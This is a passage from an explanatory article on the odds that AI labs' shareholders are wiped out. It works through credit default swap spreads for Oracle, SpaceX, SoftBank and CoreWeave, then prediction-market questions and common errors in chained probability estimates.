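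There is some evidence that AI companies share such risks. Treasury & Risk (2026), a finance magazine, reported in April that the debt of Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave fell in price together on news that OpenAI had missed its targets for new users and sales. But those companies supply OpenAI or invest in it, so I would expect its problems to hurt them, whereas Anthropic competes with it.

The same method answers all three parts of the model question. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock. If the shock happens, OpenAI's shareholders have a 50% chance of being wiped out and Anthropic's have a 30% chance. Without it, the chances are 3.5% and 1.5%. The overall chances are then 5.8% for OpenAI and 2.9% for Anthropic, close to the earlier estimates. The chance that both are wiped out is 0.8%, and the chance that at least one is wiped out is 8%.

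### How a credit spread gives a probability of default

Bond investors offer an outside check because they lose money when they misjudge the odds of default. A credit default swap is insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults.

Suppose it costs $5 a year to insure $100 of bonds, and bondholders would recover $40 after a default. The seller then risks losing $60. To break even, the seller needs the yearly chance of default to be 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%. In general:

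yearly chance of default ≈ spread ÷ (1 − recovery rate)

At 8.3% a year, the chance of a default within five years is 1 − (1 − 0.083)⁵, or about 35%.

No such spread seems to be quoted for OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenAI has no rating from the major agencies. The closest company to a lab with a quoted spread is SpaceX, which owns xAI. The table shows the formula's results for SpaceX and three companies that supply or finance the labs, under the usual assumption that bondholders recover 40%.

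| Company | Date | Five-year spread | Implied chance of default per year | Implied chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 25 November 2026 | 2.96% | 4.9% | 22% |
| Oracle | 4 December 2026 | 3.85% | 6.4% | 28% |
| SoftBank | mid-October 2026 | 4.24% | 7.1% | 31% |
| CoreWeave | 25 November 2026 | 13.14% | 21.9% | 71% |

The spreads for SpaceX and CoreWeave come from Duprey's *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (2026), which gives CoreWeave a 68% chance of default. This differs slightly from 71%, probably because Duprey accounts more exactly for when the fees are paid. SoftBank's spread comes from Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026), and Oracle's comes from a Chinese market report, 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026).

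Oracle's spread has more than tripled in a year. It was 1.12% in December 2025, which Pepperstone's *Oracle Earnings Miss* (2025) read as a 10% chance of default within five years. By April 2026 it was near 1.98%, and Spinel Capital's *What the Bond Market Knows* (2026) put the chance in the low to mid teens. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB−, 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* reports. Any rating below BBB−, the lowest "investment grade" rating, is called junk. The spread reached 2.88% in mid-October and a record 3.85% on 4 December, as investors reacted to OpenAI's missed revenue target. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* reports that Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47% that day, about 3.5 percentage points more than ten-year government bonds, so bond and swap prices implied a similar risk of default.

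Oracle's accounts help explain the worry. At the end of August, the company had $156 billion of debt and $36 billion in cash, and it planned capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion for the year. SpaceX had $93.5 billion in cash, according to Duprey. Because SpaceX also has other businesses, its spread is a poor measure of the risk at a lab that has only AI.

CoreWeave is in much more trouble. A spread of 10% or more is generally a sign of distress, according to an S&P analyst cited in Owen (2026), *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*. CoreWeave first passed that level in mid-October, when one of its bonds was trading at 77 cents on the dollar.

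### Why the true odds are lower

A home insurer charges more than it expects to pay out, and so does someone who sells default swaps. If the seller has to pay, it will probably be during a crisis, when other investments are losing money too, so the seller wants extra compensation. Wang and Chen call the probabilities behind market prices "risk-adjusted" for this reason. These probabilities give more weight to bad outcomes than a neutral forecaster would.

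Heavy demand for insurance can also raise its price. Banks that had lent money for Oracle's data centres bought swaps to protect themselves (Treasury & Risk, 2025), and hedge funds bought them too. Trading in Oracle's swaps came to about $9.2 billion in the ten weeks to 5 December 2025, compared with $410 million a year earlier. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (Dimauro, 2026) describes investors "buying up" swaps on CoreWeave and Oracle again in October 2026. A bank with a large loan to Oracle may pay more for insurance than it thinks the risk justifies.

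The recovery rate is a guess as well. If Oracle's bondholders recovered 60% instead of 40%, the same spread would imply a 40% chance of default within five years. At a recovery rate of 20%, it would imply a 22% chance.

Historical default rates are far lower than the rate implied by the swaps. Roughly 3% of companies rated BBB− default within five years, according to S&P's long-run records. But ratings change slowly, and S&P may well cut Oracle's again. Oracle's true chance of default is probably between 3% and 28%.

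A default can also leave shareholders with something, as it did at Hertz and PG&E. For CoreWeave, a forecaster might halve the implied 71% to allow for the extra compensation sellers demand, and assume that 70% of defaults wipe out the shareholders. This gives about a 25% chance that shareholders are wiped out. The halving and the 70% are both guesses, but a forecast that CoreWeave's shares will go to zero is much easier to defend than the same forecast about OpenAI or Anthropic.

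Oracle's spread also gives a rough check on the estimate for OpenAI, its most worrying customer. Suppose Oracle's true chance of default is 10%, and that it would default in 40% of the futures in which OpenAI stopped paying and in 3% of the others. If x is the chance that OpenAI stops paying:

0.40x + 0.03(1 − x) = 0.10, so x ≈ 19%

In the chain above, a shortfall with no new money occurs in only 10.5% of futures. Using 19% instead would raise the main route from 4.2% to 7.6%, and the total for OpenAI from 6% to about 9%. Lenders therefore seem somewhat more worried than the chain suggests, though this calculation depends on three guesses. If Oracle's true chance of default were only 5%, x would be about 5%.

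### What prediction markets show

None of the main public forecasting questions covers a 99% loss for a lab's shareholders. The closest ones cover milder or different events, and few people have traded on some of them.

| Question | Estimate and date | How many people or how much money |
|---|---|---|
| "AI bubble burst in 2026?" (Polymarket) | 21% on 3 June 2026, 22% in July, 6% on 10 October | $2.27 million traded by June; number of traders not shown |
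| "Which of these AI companies will shut down first?" (Manifold) | 11% each for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, April 2026 | 4 traders, play money |
| "Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B in 2027?" (Metaculus) | 82.5%, June 2026 | 2 forecasters |
| "What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?" (Polymarket) | 1.5% for less than $1.25 trillion, 4 November 2026 | $319,365 traded; number of traders not shown |

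Polymarket's bubble question is the best known. ClearMarket, which tracks both Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi, listed it in June on its page *AI bubble burst in 2026?*, with no matching contract on Kalshi. The 6% figure from October predates nearly all of the autumn decline, so it is too old to quote as a current estimate.

The rules are also unclear about timing. According to Accrue, three of the events must occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which could mean either that all three must happen within the same 90 days or that they can happen up to 90 days after the deadline.

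The total traded makes the market look more active than it is. Orrery's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* shows the price rising 5.4 percentage points in a day in July on about $2,500 of trading. One person with a few thousand dollars may have caused that rise.

The percentages in Manifold's *Which of these AI companies will shut down first?* are chances of being the first to close, not overall chances of failure. The other options were the AI search company Perplexity, at 34%, and "Other", at 32%. If traders thought there was a 50% chance that any of these companies would close, 11% for OpenAI would mean a 5.5% chance that it closed first. The market is very weak evidence in any case, because only four people bet on it and they used play money.

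The revenue question relates to the first step of the chain. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) showed 82.5%, though from only two forecasters. The estimate was probably near 45% in September 2025, judging by Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 45.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025), in which 84 people forecast whether it would be above that level. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $80 billion by the end of October 2026, so a high estimate is reasonable. But the question could resolve "yes" on Anthropic's revenue alone, even if OpenAI ran out of money.

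Polymarket's traders gave a 65.5% chance that Anthropic's valuation would fall between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Its value at the first close was outside that range on either share count, though only narrowly on the fully diluted count.

Traders in larger markets can be surprised too. On the night of Sunday 22 November, they gave Jensen Huang an 11% chance of returning as Nvidia's chief executive, and he was back within hours. Trading on three related contracts had passed $11 million, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11%*. An event with an 11% chance should happen about one time in nine, so his return doesn't prove the odds were wrong. But the traders evidently didn't know what Nvidia's board was about to do, and they would probably know just as little about a lab's private talks with its lenders.

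A market on the model question itself would probably overstate the chance of a wipe-out. Suppose the price implied 6% and a trader was sure the true figure was 2%. The trader could pay $94 for a contract that pays $100 at the end of 2031 if the lab survives. The expected payment is $98, a return of less than 1% a year, while government bonds pay about 5%. Unless the market paid interest on the money, the trader would have no financial reason to correct the price.

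### Common errors

The most damaging error is to multiply the probabilities of dependent steps as if the steps were independent. Across all futures, OpenAI might have a 12% chance of being refused new money and a 6% chance of leaving its shareholders with nothing. Multiplying these by the 35% chance of a shortfall gives 0.25%, about a seventeenth of the correct 4.2%. The steps cause one another, so each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened.

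Splitting a story into many steps can also make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%. Some of those steps may be nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened, but people hesitate to write down 99%. It helps to check whether merging two steps changes the answer. In the chain above, the 40% in the third step covers suppliers, buyers and the court. If these were three separate steps, each would need to be about 74% to give the same figure.

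Forecasters who work out one route to zero carefully tend to forget the others. Leaving out the other routes would lower the estimate for OpenAI from 6% to 4.2%, a cut of 30%, and the estimate for Anthropic from 3% to 1.8%, a cut of 40%. The safer a lab's finances are, the larger the share of its remaining risk that comes from events unrelated to revenue.

Critics more often make the opposite mistake and treat the probability of a fall as the probability of a wipe-out. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's proposed question concerns a 30% fall, and its figures of 50% for "yes" and 50% for "no" are probably placeholders rather than a forecast that the bubble will burst. In the chain for OpenAI, stopping after the shortfall gives 35%, and stopping after investors refuse gives 10.5%. Either could be a good estimate of the chance of a large fall in the share price, but the chance that shareholders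 lose everything through this chain is 4.2%.
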